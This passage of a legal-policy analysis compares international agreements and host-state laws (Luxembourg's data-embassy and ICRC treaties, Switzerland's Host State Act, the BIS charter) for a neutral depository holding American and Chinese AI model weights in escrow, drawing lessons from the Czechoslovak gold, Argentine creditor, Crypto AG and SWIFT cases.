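- Article 5 applies where Luxembourg supplies the data centre. It repeats Estonia's terms on working condition, lease cost and access.
- Article 5 bis makes the data centre inviolable, whether Luxembourg provides it or the ICRC rents it from a local company. Officials need approval to enter, with the same presumption in emergencies.
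- Article 5 ter obliges Luxembourg to protect the data centre from intrusion and damage to the standard of its own data centres, but only if Luxembourg provides it.
- Article 5 quater treats the equipment and licences needed to run the data centre as the ICRC's assets and gives them immunity from legal process.

The protected "data centre" is only the part of the facility that the ICRC uses. Police with a warrant for another customer could still enter the rest of the building, so a depository should have its own power lines, locks and cameras.

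Article 6 protects the ICRC's archives wherever they are. The archives include all documents, data, information systems and equipment that "belong to, are used or held by" the ICRC, and expressly include data on any device "containing data hosted by the ICRC". This is the best archives clause so far for a depository because it names data, applies regardless of ownership, and covers storage equipment as well as the files on it.

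### Files in a contractor's hands

Raab-Gray and Marelli give the fullest account of what these articles mean. Both work for the ICRC, she as legal counsel in Luxembourg and he as head of its data protection office in Geneva. They write in their own names, but the treaty protects their employer, and they tend to choose the broader reading where the text allows more than one.

Raab-Gray and Marelli argue that data remains part of the ICRC's archives when a contractor processes it, even in a commercial cloud, as long as the ICRC keeps some control over it. They take their test for control from the international lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who ask whether the organisation can still access, modify and delete the data or transfer it to someone else. The control need not be exclusive. To support this, Raab-Gray and Marelli cite UN practice and the *Tehran Hostages* case, in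 which the International Court of Justice found Iran in continuing breach of its duty to protect the US embassy's archives while militants had the papers. The comparison is imperfect because the militants took the papers by force, while a contractor receives files with the customer's consent. The confidentiality clauses in cloud contracts are probably better evidence that the organisation never meant to give up its protection.

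The control test would cause trouble for a depository. An ordinary organisation can open and delete its own files, but a good escrow system would prevent the custodian from doing either alone. If the depository stored its files with a contractor, a litigant could argue that the depository had too little control over them for them to be its archives. The depository could avoid this argument by keeping the drives itself, so that it plainly "held" the files. Alternatively, its agreement could state that the technical limits on its access don't affect inviolability.

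Renting also makes it less clear whether the server room counts as the organisation's premises. Raab-Gray and Marelli think that dedicated, clearly separated servers in someone else's building could qualify. Space on servers shared with other customers would not, although the data there would still be archives. No state or organisation has explicitly endorsed treating a data centre as premises, which is presumably why the ICRC wanted Article 5 bis.

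Article 5 quater is less clear about rented machines. Raab-Gray and Marelli note that it doesn't require the ICRC to own the equipment. On their reading, a leasing company could not use a Luxembourg court to repossess its server after a missed payment. The government's commentary on the bill describes the immunity more narrowly, as covering equipment and licences that the ICRC has installed. A server that the ICRC leases and installs is immune on either reading, but one that the data centre's owner had already installed might not be, so a depository would be safer buying its machines.

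### Hacking and the duty to protect

The IAEA agreement protects property from "search", which suggests a physical search. Articles 4 and 6 of Luxembourg's agreement with the Red Cross ban cyber interference, which makes clear that Luxembourg's authorities may not do remotely what they cannot do in person. Raab-Gray and Marelli interpret the ban to cover surveillance and accessing, altering or disrupting data. Article 7 also protects data in transit from interception. That protection would matter most to a depository on the days of deposit and release, when files or key shares might cross the host's networks.

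Inviolability, unlike immunity, requires the host to protect the servers from intruders as well as stay out itself. Article 5 ter sets out this duty for physical intrusion, and Article 11 deals with cyberattacks. Luxembourg must warn the ICRC of new threats it learns about, notify it without undue delay if it finds that an attack is imminent or under way, and provide the information it has about any attack that has directly harmed the organisation. These duties also cover commercial data centres.

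Article 11 does not oblige Luxembourg to stop an attack. Raab-Gray and Marelli say that it covers only one part of a wider duty, and they attribute its limits to the ICRC's need for independence. A state that controls the local networks may be far better at detecting attackers than the organisation it hosts, but the organisation may look like the host's client if it lets the host defend it closely. If the host retaliated against the attacker, the attacker's government might also blame the ICRC. This problem would be worse for a depository guarding American and Chinese models, since its own members would be among the most likely attackers.

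### When a company runs the building

Estonia owns its data and servers and deals with the Luxembourg state, so the government that owns the property also holds the protection. The ICRC holds information that belongs to or concerns other people, and it may rent from a company, so its agreement covers in more detail property that the ICRC doesn't own.

| | Estonia, 2017 | Red Cross, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
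| Data covered | What Estonia stores on the premises | What the ICRC owns, uses or holds, wherever it is |
| Servers covered | Those Estonia owns | Rented ones too, on Raab-Gray and Marelli's reading |
| Who holds the immunity | Estonia, for its equipment | The ICRC, its staff, and contractors' staff for official acts |
| Who provides the room | Luxembourg | Luxembourg or a local company |
| Host's duty to guard the room | To the standard of its own protection | The same, but spelled out only for a room it provides |
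| Hacking by the host | No express ban | Expressly banned |
| Notice to terminate | 24 months | At least 6 months |

The ICRC keeps most of its protections when it rents from a commercial landlord. Luxembourg's police still cannot enter the ICRC's section, but Article 5 ter no longer obliges the state to guard it. Raab-Gray and Marelli explain that the authorities may be unable to protect a private building as effectively as their own.

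The landlord's employees get some protection under Article 16 bis. The agreement defines an expert as any individual who provides services to the ICRC, including through a company's contract with it. Experts have immunity from arrest and from giving evidence about what they do in that role. A Luxembourg judge could not make a maintenance engineer describe the contents of a server. But only individuals can be experts, so the company has no immunity of its own and relies on the protection of the ICRC's data and equipment.

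That protection binds only Luxembourg. Raab-Gray and Marelli worry about laws such as the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets the United States make agreements allowing each side to order the other's service providers to hand over data for criminal cases. An order can forbid the provider from telling its customer, in which case the ICRC would not know to assert its immunity.

Under Article 10, Luxembourg must exclude ICRC data from any such agreement it makes. Luxembourg's Council of State, which reviews bills, questioned how this would work. In its opinion, which is in the parliamentary file, it warned that demanding an exception each time could hamper negotiations and harm cooperation with the EU and other states. Parliament nevertheless approved the agreement by 59 votes to none.

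Even if Luxembourg keeps its promise, Article 10 doesn't help when the landlord is an American company that the United States can order directly. e-Estonia names the American firm Dell EMC and the Swedish firms Ericsson and Telia among the partners that helped develop Estonia's own government cloud. Supplying equipment gives a company much less access than running it, but a depository should still ask which suppliers can reach its machines through updates or remote support.

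### Monaco, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia

On 15 July 2021, Monaco became the second state, after Estonia, to sign a data embassy agreement with Luxembourg. Monaco covers about two square kilometres, too small an area to keep a backup far enough from the original to survive a natural disaster. Luxembourg now holds a copy of Monaco's government cloud in Bissen. The Council of State describes the Red Cross hosting clauses as largely inspired by the Estonian and Monégasque agreements, so Monaco's agreement seems to have added little that was legally new.

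Bahrain and Saudi Arabia have instead turned to domestic legislation to protect foreign data. *Data embassies*, an August 2026 critique in Internet Policy Review, describes Bahrain as the only country to have passed a data embassy law, which it did in 2018. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025, and the critique still describes it as a draft.

A standing law would let a depository set up faster, since the host would already have decided what to offer. But a parliament can amend a statute, while a treaty would still bind the state if parliament did so. A depository in either country should therefore insist on a treaty as well. The critique also notes that Saudi Arabia's plans rely on American chips, cloud platforms and software, which would leave suppliers open to US orders. In March 2026, drone strikes hit Amazon data centres in the region. An offline vault would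 be a less obvious target than a cloud provider's campus, but a depository there should still keep a second copy on another continent.

### Adapting the clauses for rival states

A data embassy protects the owner of the data from the host state. An escrow must also protect the deposit from its owner. If the United States and China each leased a room in Luxembourg, as Estonia did, both rooms would be safe from the Luxembourg police. But the Americans could still enter their own room and replace the drive, and Luxembourg would breach its agreement if it admitted a Chinese inspector without American approval. The two governments would therefore need a joint depository and several clauses that differ from those in Estonia's agreement.

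The access clauses would have to change first. Both agreements let an authorised representative of the guest approve entry. A depository could require three approvals, from its own representative and from one named by each treaty party. In an emergency, the agreement could presume all three approvals. Officials would then have to notify both parties immediately, leave when the danger passes, and let the parties check the seals afterwards.

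The archives clause of the Red Cross agreement could stay almost as it is, with weights, keys and key shares added by name. The immunity would need a new rule on owners' claims, because a developer that regretted its deposit might ask a Luxembourg court to return its property. Estonia's data embassy doesn't raise this problem because Estonia stores its own data there. The agreement should bar such claims and send the developer to the treaty's own procedure. Article 19 would have to be removed, because it lets the ICRC waive immunity in its "sole opinion", with a written decision by its president or a delegate. Waiving immunity for the deposits should require both parties' consent.

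The United States and China should also undertake, in the founding treaty, not to interfere by cyber means. Luxembourg is the only state that gives this undertaking, and it is probably a smaller threat to the deposits than either of the two governments whose developers made them. Luxembourg should warn both governments of attacks at the same time, even if it suspects one of them. Otherwise, a host that relied on one for intelligence might hesitate to tell the other.

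Article 10 covers only agreements about criminal offences, and only those that Luxembourg makes. A depository's founders would want it to cover intelligence and export control too, but EU law may limit what Luxembourg can offer. The Council of State doubted whether a bilateral treaty could narrow the reach of the EU's data protection regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The EU's controls on exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, are also set by a regulation, so a clause guaranteeing that the drives could leave Luxembourg might meet the same objection. The founders would be wise to get the EU's agreement first.

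The arbitration clause treats a dispute as a matter between guest and host, but a dispute over access to a deposit would directly affect the United States and China, so both should have the right to take part. The Estonian agreement bars Estonians and Luxembourgers from serving as third arbitrator, and bars a president of the International Court of Justice of either nationality from making any necessary appointments. A depository's agreement should extend both rules to Americans and Chinese.

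The termination clause would need the most rewriting. The Red Cross notice period of six months is short for finding a new host that two rivals accept, and Estonia's 24 months would be safer. When the agreement ends, Luxembourg must hand everything back to the guest's representative. Returning a model to its developer would end the escrow, so the clause should send the deposits to a successor depository that both parties have approved. If there is none, the deposits should stay inviolable. The fallback of treating them like Luxembourg's own archives would be too weak, because a host's courts and parliament can normally get access to the state's own records.

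Luxembourg's alliances are a problem that redrafting cannot solve. Luxembourg belongs to NATO and stores data for it, which may have reassured Estonia but would do little to reassure China. Switzerland belongs to neither NATO nor the EU, and its government has its own digital-embassy proposal.

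## Switzerland as a neutral host, with Austria compared

Switzerland's neutrality might make it more acceptable to China than Luxembourg, but it would not prevent the Swiss police from entering a depository. Neutrality concerns how a state treats other states that are at war with each other, while immunity concerns how a host treats a guest on its own territory, including in peacetime. Luxembourg, a NATO member, has promised not to enter Estonia's server room, whereas a neutral state that had made no such promise could search a depository whenever its own law allowed. A depository would have to obtain immunity separately, which a Swiss statute makes possible.

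### The Host State Act

The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007) lists thirteen kinds of body that can receive privileges and immunities. They include intergovernmental organisations, bodies established by treaty, international courts, and a catch-all category of "other international bodies". The available protections include inviolability of premises, property and archives, immunity from lawsuits and from the enforcement of judgments, and freedom of communication.

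No body is entitled to every privilege and immunity on the list. The Act makes the tax and customs exemptions available to all thirteen kinds of body, but access to the rest depends on international law and practice, the body's legal status and the importance of its role in international relations. According to the foreign ministry's overview, FDFA's *Host State Act*, a separate ordinance determines how much each kind of body can get. The headquarters agreement then sets the terms for each organisation.

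The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, decides whether to grant immunities. The Act already allows it to sign treaties on them, but it must first consult the canton concerned and its neighbours about any grant lasting a year or more. It can also provide interest-free building loans, repayable within 50 years, and order extra police protection.

The same government can revoke a body's immunities, or rescind the agreement that provides for them, if it finds that the body has abused them. This power would be a risk for a depository holding a model that frightened the Swiss public. Its headquarters agreement could allow only arbitrators to find an abuse and keep the immunities in force until they do.

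### Would a depository qualify?

Every applicant must be active in Switzerland and in international relations, and must have non-profit purposes of international use. Its presence must also be "of special interest to Switzerland", which gives the Federal Council broad discretion to refuse. Beyond these conditions, whether a depository qualifies depends mostly on who founds it.

| Founders | Likely category | Main conditions | Prospects |
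| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two states, by treaty | Intergovernmental organisation | The Act sets no minimum number of members | Good |
| Two states, as part of a wider AI treaty | Body established by treaty | The treaty gives it tasks in carrying out that treaty | Good |
| States and companies together | Quasi-governmental organisation | Most members are states or public bodies, and it operates in at least two states | Possible |
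| Companies working with governments | Other international body (Article 14) | See below | Poor at first |
| Companies alone, through a charity | Non-governmental organisation | Can receive subsidies | No immunity under the Act |

Article 14 applies only "by way of exception". The body must work closely with states or intergovernmental organisations on tasks that are normally theirs. It must also play a key role in an important area of international relations and have wide international recognition, and the immunities must contribute substantially to its mandate. A depository founded by developers could meet the first condition if a treaty named it as keeper of the reference copies. Wide recognition would be harder to achieve, because a new depository would first need deposits, and it would need immunity to attract them.

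The developers would do better to persuade their governments to found the depository and then pay for it. Two governments could sign a short treaty creating a small secretariat with a vault, and the Act would treat the secretariat as a treaty body.

### Personal data in the weights

Language models can memorise names, addresses and other details from their training data. A person who suspected this might ask a depository to disclose or delete the data, and a regulator might want to inspect the file. The depository would have to decrypt the model to comply with either request.

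Since September 2023, the Swiss Data Protection Act has not applied to personal data processed by institutions that are eligible under the Host State Act and enjoy immunity from jurisdiction, according to *The revised Swiss data protection act and international organisations* (2023) by the law firm LALIVE. The firm regards this mainly as a clarification, since the Federal Council had long held that the Act did not apply to international organisations. The old text exempted only the Red Cross by name, which left other bodies unsure whether the Act applied to them.

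The exemption covers the depository but not the developer. LALIVE notes that both Swiss and EU law restrict transfers of personal data to an international organisation that lacks adequate safeguards. The depository might therefore have to adopt its own data-protection rules before a European developer could lawfully send it anything.

### The bank in Basel

Switzerland's closest precedent for a depository is the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own and use to hold part of their reserves. Under its 1930 charter, reprinted in the BIS's *Basic Texts* (2019), the bank and everything deposited with it are immune "in time of peace and in time of war" from expropriation, seizure, export bans and similar measures. Switzerland promised six other governments that it would not repeal or amend the charter without their agreement.

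A 1936 protocol extended the protection to assets that other institutions hold for the bank. This would suit a depository that kept spare copies or key shares with custodians in several countries, because those holdings would have the same immunity as the main vault in any state that had joined the protocol. The protocol defines deposits as gold, securities, precious objects and anything else that banks customarily accept, so a drive in a safe might qualify, but a key share sent over a network probably would not.

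Under the 1987 headquarters agreement, the bank's premises are inviolable, and so are any documents or data media it owns or possesses, "at all times and in all places". The agreement also lets data media enter and leave Switzerland without restriction, although the bank might have to show that this covers media belonging to its depositors.

The agreement's most useful idea is to treat the bank's own money differently from its deposits. A business that has a banking contract with the BIS can sue the bank and, if it wins a final judgment, have the bank's property seized. Even then, nobody can seize the deposits unless the bank expressly agreed beforehand. Similarly, a depository could let an unpaid builder with a final judgment collect from the depository's operating account, but nobody could ever seize the drives.

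The security clause in Switzerland's 1987 agreement with the BIS protects the hosted organization less than its counterpart in Austria's agreement with the IAEA. Austria must settle with the IAEA any security precautions that would affect the agency. Under Article 25 of the 1987 agreement, Switzerland keeps the right to take "all appropriate safeguards" for its security and only has to contact the bank as promptly as circumstances permit. The Swiss government might rely on that clause to seize a drive first and negotiate afterwards. The BIS would have a strong defence in its 1930 charter, because the 1987 agreement leaves the charter's immunities intact. A new depository would have no such charter, so its founding treaty should prohibit seizure even on security grounds.

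Either side can withdraw from the 1987 agreement on two years' notice, and again the charter would remain in force. The equivalent for a depository would be a founding treaty that Switzerland also signed, with the core protections written into it so that they would still apply if a headquarters agreement ended.

China has accepted similar terms. Its 1998 agreement with the BIS on the bank's Hong Kong office exempts deposits from seizure by "executive, judicial or legislative action", makes the bank's data and data media inviolable, and lets the bank send data in and out of Hong Kong without restriction. The agreement covers a bank that held reserves, not foreign AI models, but Chinese negotiators would find it hard to call such clauses unprecedented. The United States was not among the governments that concluded the 1936 protocol.

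### The Czechoslovak gold, 1939

German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. Czechoslovakia's national bank had about 23 tonnes of gold on deposit with the BIS, which held the gold in its own name at the Bank of England in London. Within days, German officials forced the national bank's directors to order the BIS to transfer the gold to the account of the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. The BIS found the order formally valid and carried it out.

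The charter's immunities protected the deposit from seizure by governments and courts. They did not help in this case because the order came from the depositor, through the right channel and with genuine signatures. No rule required the officials in Basel to ask whether the people who signed were free to refuse.

The immunity even kept Britain from saving the gold held through the BIS, which was lost. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir John Simon, told the British parliament that the treaties of 1930 and 1936 prevented his government from stopping the Bank of England from obeying the BIS. The Czechoslovak national bank also held some 27 tonnes of gold in London in its own name, outside the BIS and without its immunity. The Germans tried to move that gold too, but it stayed in London because Britain froze Czechoslovak assets.

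An AI depository with American and Chinese depositors is unlikely to receive orders from an occupied country, but a home state could pressure its developer into sending a withdrawal request that is just as formally correct. The Estonian agreement requires Luxembourg to hold the data until a legal representative of Estonia appears, but it gives no way to recognise a representative who is acting under threat.

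Four rules would have changed the outcome in 1939, or at least made a different one possible:

- No depositor can withdraw material without the other treaty party's consent.
- A withdrawal takes effect only after a waiting period, perhaps 30 days, and the depository notifies every party on the first day.
- An invasion, a coup or a disputed change of government automatically suspends instructions from the state concerned.
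- A panel with members from outside the host state decides when the suspension ends.

The first rule is the strongest because it does not require anyone to detect duress. The others matter when both parties agree but one is under duress. A party could exploit a suspension under these rules to delay an inspection, so the treaty should suspend withdrawals but not the other party's right to check the seals.

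### Argentina's creditors, 2009–2010

The second test of the bank's immunity came from private creditors. NML Capital and EM Limited, two Cayman Islands investment funds, held unpaid Argentine debt. A New York court had awarded them $284 million and $724 million plus interest, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Justice's (2012) decision on a later complaint by the funds. On 5 November 2009 a judge in Basel attached whatever Argentina or its central bank held at the BIS, and the local debt-enforcement office told the bank to block the assets.

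The bank replied by letter that it was immune, and did not file an objection in court. A supervisory authority declared the orders void in April 2010, and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld that decision on appeal in *136 III 379* (2010). The headquarters agreement clearly barred anyone from attaching deposits without the bank's prior consent, which the bank had never given. The violation was so obvious that the enforcement office should not have executed the orders.

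The creditors argued that Argentina had moved billions to Basel to hide them from people with valid claims, and that immunity should not protect an abuse. A depository could face the same argument. The court refused to decide whether the accusation was true. It reasoned that an organisation would lose its independence if national judges could rule on which of its activities were necessary and which were abusive. The agreement left any question of abuse to Switzerland and the bank, and ultimately to arbitrators.

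That left the creditors with no tribunal they could go to themselves, which they said violated Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court accepted that the article applied and that individuals had no direct way to challenge the immunity of the deposits. It still found the restriction proportionate, because attachments would interfere with the bank's central task of holding reserves. The creditors could only ask the Swiss government to take the matter up.

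A rival company claiming that deposited weights embodied its trade secrets would probably get the same answer, if the treaty named safekeeping as the depository's purpose and protected deposits as clearly. Austria looks less safe on this point because its Constitutional Court struck down OPEC's immunity for lack of another remedy. However, the OPEC case concerned an employee suing the organisation itself, whereas the funds wanted to collect another party's debt. The Swiss Host State Act also requires the Federal Council to ensure that each organisation provides a way to settle its contract and staff disputes, which should prevent most cases like OPEC's.

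A void order can still cause delay. More than five months passed between the attachment and the decision that annulled it. If a treaty gave inspectors ten days to examine a model, cautious employees could use up all ten waiting for advice on a void blocking order. The depository's rules should require employees to let the inspection continue despite such an order.

### What the law of neutrality requires

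The main rules date from two Hague conventions of 1907, and they apply only during an armed conflict between states. A neutral state must not take part in the fighting or supply either side with war material, and must not let them use its territory for military operations. In return, the warring states must respect its territory. (Germany had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality and invaded it anyway in 1914.)

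The rules for private trade are looser. A neutral state need not stop its companies from exporting arms, or anything else useful to an army, but if it restricts such exports, it must restrict them equally for both sides. The conventions also forbid warring states from setting up radio stations on neutral soil to communicate with their forces. They do not mention software, so lawyers have to argue by analogy.

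Suppose the United States and China went to war while each had a model stored in Switzerland. Storing the two encrypted files would not breach Swiss neutrality, because neither army would be using them. Releasing the Chinese weights to American inspectors could breach it if the model had military uses. The depository would make the release under its own treaty, but Switzerland would be involved if it had to issue an export licence, and much more so if a Swiss official held one of the key shares. The simplest solution is for the host to hold no key share and for the treaty to suspend all releases between parties at war with each other. The suspension would benefit whichever side had more to hide, but a neutral host could hardly agree to any other rule.

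### Sanctions and two votes in 2026

The law of neutrality does not prohibit economic sanctions. The Swiss Federal Council's page on a 2026 referendum, *Neutrality Initiative* (2026), says that Switzerland may take part in them and that it largely adopted the EU's sanctions after Russia attacked Ukraine. Such sanctions typically freeze the assets of listed people and companies and forbid anyone to make resources available to them. If Switzerland listed a developer, a depository without immunity might be unable to return the developer's drives.

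The referendum was on writing a stricter form of neutrality into the Swiss constitution. The proposal would have barred Switzerland from cooperating with a military alliance unless Switzerland was attacked or about to be. It would also have barred sanctions on states at war, except for UN sanctions and measures to stop other countries' sanctions from being evaded through Switzerland. On 27 September 2026, 70.15% of voters and all 26 cantons rejected it, according to Fakti.bg's *Swiss Foreign Minister Ruled Out Rejecting Neutrality After Referendum*.

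Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reported that Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis told the press the result was not a vote against neutrality, and that the government could go on deciding about sanctions case by case. That case-by-case approach is the difficulty for a depository. The rejected text would have suited the United States and China unusually well, because both can veto UN sanctions in the Security Council, and Switzerland could therefore scarcely have sanctioned either of them during a war.

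Russia's reaction suggests how a sanctioned depositor might see its host. The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin* reports that Moscow shared the view that the sanctions had breached Swiss neutrality, and urged voters to back the initiative. Moscow had an obvious interest in the outcome, but trust depends on what the depositor believes, and a Chinese company that expected Western sanctions would have reason to worry about Swiss ones.

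In the second vote, on 29 November, 54.3% of voters approved an amendment that makes it easier to export war materiel to 36 partner states, including when they are in an armed conflict, as long as this is compatible with Swiss neutrality. Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026) names the United States among the partners. Fakti.bg's *Switzerland approves freer arms exports* describes all 36 as Western and reports that the duty to treat warring states equally still rules out deliveries to Ukraine.

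The amendment covers weapons and military components, so it would not normally apply to the weights of a commercial model. But its list of favoured states includes the other depositor in the example and not China. A general assurance of neutrality would therefore be worth less to China than a specific treaty promise that no Swiss sanction or export rule will apply to the deposits. Switzerland sets its own sanctions policy, so its government could make that promise.

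### Austria's neutrality inside the EU

Austria could not make the same promise alone. A 1955 constitutional law establishes its neutrality and bars it from joining military alliances or allowing foreign bases on its soil. But Austria joined the EU in 1995, and EU sanctions regulations apply directly in every member state. An Austrian depository would have to obey an EU asset freeze from the day it took effect, unless the depository's immunity or an exemption in the regulation applied.

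New EU sanctions regimes need the unanimous agreement of the member governments, so Austria could block one or insist on an exemption for the depository, but it would be under heavy pressure not to use its veto. Switzerland has no vote on EU sanctions but can decline to adopt them, which it has seldom done since 2022. I would prefer the Swiss position, because a treaty can bind Switzerland in advance.

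Exports work similarly. Under a 2021 EU regulation on dual-use items, Austrian officials issue licences for anything on the EU's list that leaves the union, including software and technology sent electronically. Sending a drive from Vienna to another EU state usually needs no licence, but returning it to the United States or China would need one if the EU had listed its contents. A standing EU authorisation covers most listed items going to the United States and a few other close partners, but not to China, so the Chinese developer might have to apply for a licence to get its model back while the American developer did not.

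The IAEA's exemption from Austrian export restrictions dates from 1957, before Austria joined the EU. EU law generally respects treaties that a member state made with non-members before joining, so the agency can argue that its exemption still holds. A new depository in Vienna would lack that argument and would need the EU to write an exemption into EU law or to join the depository's treaty, either of which could take years.

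### Operating in Switzerland without immunity

A developer's foundation that failed to qualify under the Host State Act could still rent a vault in Zurich. It would be subject to all of Swiss law, including two articles of the Criminal Code that could make its ordinary work an offence.

Article 271 forbids anyone to perform an official act for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission, or to help with one. The usual penalty is a fine or up to three years in prison. Swiss authorities have applied the article mainly to people collecting evidence for foreign proceedings. It could also cover an American official inspecting the Chinese deposit for the US government, and an employee who let the official in. The article could also protect employees, who could cite it if a foreign court ordered them to collect evidence in the vault.

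Article 273 punishes anyone who obtains a business secret for a foreign government, organisation or company, or who makes one available to them. Release from escrow fits that description fairly well. The owner's consent will generally prevent an offence, provided that no Swiss public interest is at stake. The courts also look for a sufficient link between the secret and Switzerland, which a foreign model merely stored there may lack. But escrow has to work even if the depositor changes its mind, and an employee who released the weights over the depositor's protest could not be sure that consent given years earlier still counted.

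A treaty could solve both problems by declaring that inspections and releases under its terms are lawful in Switzerland. Immunity for staff alone would not cover the inspectors, who work for their governments. The BIS agreement gives visiting representatives of member central banks immunity for what they do as part of their duties, and this immunity continues after they leave. A depository could copy that article, replacing "representatives" with "inspectors".

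The third obstacle is Switzerland's own export licensing. Under its Goods Control Act, listed dual-use goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country, even if they were only there for safekeeping. Through 2025, neither the Swiss list nor the EU's named model weights as such, but both included some encryption products, with wide exceptions. A depository might need a licence for its hardware now, and another for the models it holds if the next revision lists them. Its founders should ask for a licence, or better an exemption, covering every planned destination before the first deposit arrives. If they wait until a release is due, the Swiss government will have to decide whether one rival may receive the other's model.

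### A "Vienna Convention for digital embassies"

Switzerland has begun to promote itself as a place to store other states' data. Becoming a "digital host state", with better security for data centres and cloud services, is one of three priorities in its 2026 digital strategy, according to Biometric Update's *eID among key themes of Digital Switzerland Strategy*. The stated aim is to protect the international organisations in Geneva.

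The World Economic Forum is drafting a global framework for digital embassies. At a session on 20 January 2026, summarised in Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026), the Swiss State Secretary Alexandre Fasel compared the framework to a "Vienna Convention" that would save governments from negotiating each bilateral agreement from scratch. He conceded that "digital embassy" was something of a misnomer. He also presented Switzerland as a host, citing its neutrality, stability and scientific expertise.

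The comparison with the Vienna Convention is overstated, because the convention binds the states that have joined it, while the Forum described guiding principles that governments could draw on in their own agreements. The principles cover access rights, jurisdiction, dispute resolution, encryption and the ability to move data elsewhere. The Forum planned to publish a draft in Jeddah in April 2026 and then consult for twelve months, so the text would stay a draft until at least spring 2027.

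The framework is also meant for a different problem. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, told the session that many countries lack the water and energy for large data centres, and the Forum wants to let them run AI systems abroad while keeping control of their data. Cathy Li, who leads the Forum's work on AI, suggested that governments might keep training at home and let only the use of trained models cross borders. Escrow, by contrast, must also restrict the owner's control. Interested governments could still, with little effort, use the consultation to propose an optional clause on joint deposits, under which no single state, including the one that owns the data, could have a deposit moved or opened.

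## Crypto AG and SWIFT: neutral companies without immunity

Developers who didn't want to wait for a treaty could hand their weights to a private company in a neutral country. Two companies show how this can go wrong. Foreign intelligence services secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by its customers, carries payment messages between banks. It kept a copy of its data in the United States and had to obey American orders.

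### The secret owners of Crypto AG

Governments bought Crypto AG's machines to encrypt their diplomatic and military messages. In 1951 its Swedish founder, Boris Hagelin, met a representative of US intelligence in Washington. According to the National Security Archive (2020), the meeting reportedly led to an understanding that gave the United States some control over the company's devices. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. More than 120 countries were customers, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*

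Crypto AG exported some machines with strong encryption and others that an informed intelligence service could break. In 1977 the US National Security Agency complained that Syria's diplomatic messages had suddenly become unreadable. An engineer, Peter Frutiger, had apparently fixed the Syrian machines without permission, and the chief executive fired him, as The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6* recounts.

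That same year the company's former head of research, probably Frutiger, told the Swiss federal police that the company belonged to German and American intelligence. The police asked army specialists to examine a suspect machine. They didn't get one until 1982, and a year later they could neither prove nor rule out tampering. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the parliamentary committee that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, describes this episode.

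### What the Swiss authorities knew

Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. The company dismissed him soon after his return, and the press reported his story. In 1994 the Swiss police questioned Bühler and 20 other people, including employees and board members. Only two could describe any alleged tampering. The police traced the company's ownership to a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, but closed their inquiry in 1995 without identifying the owners.

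The Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 which foreign services were behind Crypto AG, but it told the police that it had no evidence of any. According to GPDel, the service wanted to break the weak machines' encryption itself, and it later obtained the technical details with American consent. At any one time, only its chief and one or two colleagues knew about the operation. No defence minister learned of it until 2019.

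The committee concluded that Switzerland shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. It also found that Swiss law still lets the intelligence service and a foreign partner jointly use a Swiss company to spy on other countries. The Swiss Federal Council agreed in its reply, *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), that the service should have informed its political superiors, and it blamed officials for hiding the operation from them.

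The Swiss government denied any breach of the 1907 Hague rules on neutrality. The Zurich lawyer Oliver Diggelmann told Swissinfo that the affair clearly violated neutrality law, while the political scientist Laurent Goetschel thought the question mattered only if the authorities knew. At least a few officials did know. The government also noted that hardly any foreign states had complained, but governments rarely disclose that someone has read their messages.

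A Swiss minister could therefore have promised in good faith in 2005 that Switzerland would leave a depository alone, while the intelligence service was using a Swiss supplier to read foreign messages. A headquarters agreement should forbid the host from gaining access through suppliers or employees. The treaty parties should also be able to test the equipment, since the government may not know what its intelligence service is doing.

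### Checking owners, staff and suppliers

A depository should require each important supplier to name the people who ultimately own it, and should let both treaty parties inspect the evidence. If ownership traces back to a foundation that won't identify its backers, the depository should buy elsewhere. A clean audit would not be enough. Crypto Museum, whose staff advised the journalists who exposed the Crypto AG operation, lists an audit firm and a Liechtenstein law firm among the businesses that played a part in it.

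Staff checks are less useful than they look, because a handful of managers kept Crypto AG's secret and most employees didn't know it. Frutiger's repairs were a better warning than anything the police learned in interviews. A depository could let its technicians report faults directly to both treaty parties, and bar managers from dismissing anyone who does so until both parties have investigated.

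GPDel was satisfied that Crypto AG had never sold the Swiss government weak machines, and attributed this to the government's ability to inspect the devices and influence their design. But another Swiss company did sell the government insecure devices. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), the broadcaster SRF identified that company as Omnisec, and the bank UBS had also bought weakened devices.

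The committee recommended that the Swiss government buy encryption only from domestic suppliers whose development and production it can control. A depository with American and Chinese depositors can't follow that advice, since no supplier would be domestic to both. But before the drives leave the country, each developer can encrypt its weights with equipment it has tested. The machine that combines the key shares at release is harder to secure, because both sides have to trust it. They could each pick units at random from the same batch, take some apart, and seal the rest for later use.

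Even a sound supplier can become unavailable. After the affair became known within the government, Switzerland revoked the general export licences of two successor companies and later stopped deciding on individual applications until a criminal inquiry ended. Police seized almost 400 devices. GPDel considered the export measures unjustified, but the Swiss Federal Council defended them. A depository that relied on one manufacturer might be unable to replace a broken machine on the day of a release, so it should keep spares.

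### SWIFT and the American subpoenas

SWIFT had about 7,800 financial institutions as customers in 2006. The Los Angeles Times' *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law* put its traffic at about 11 million transactions a day. SWIFT was headquartered in Belgium and stored messages for 124 days at operations centres in Europe and the United States. The second centre protected the service against breakdowns but also put European payment records in the United States.

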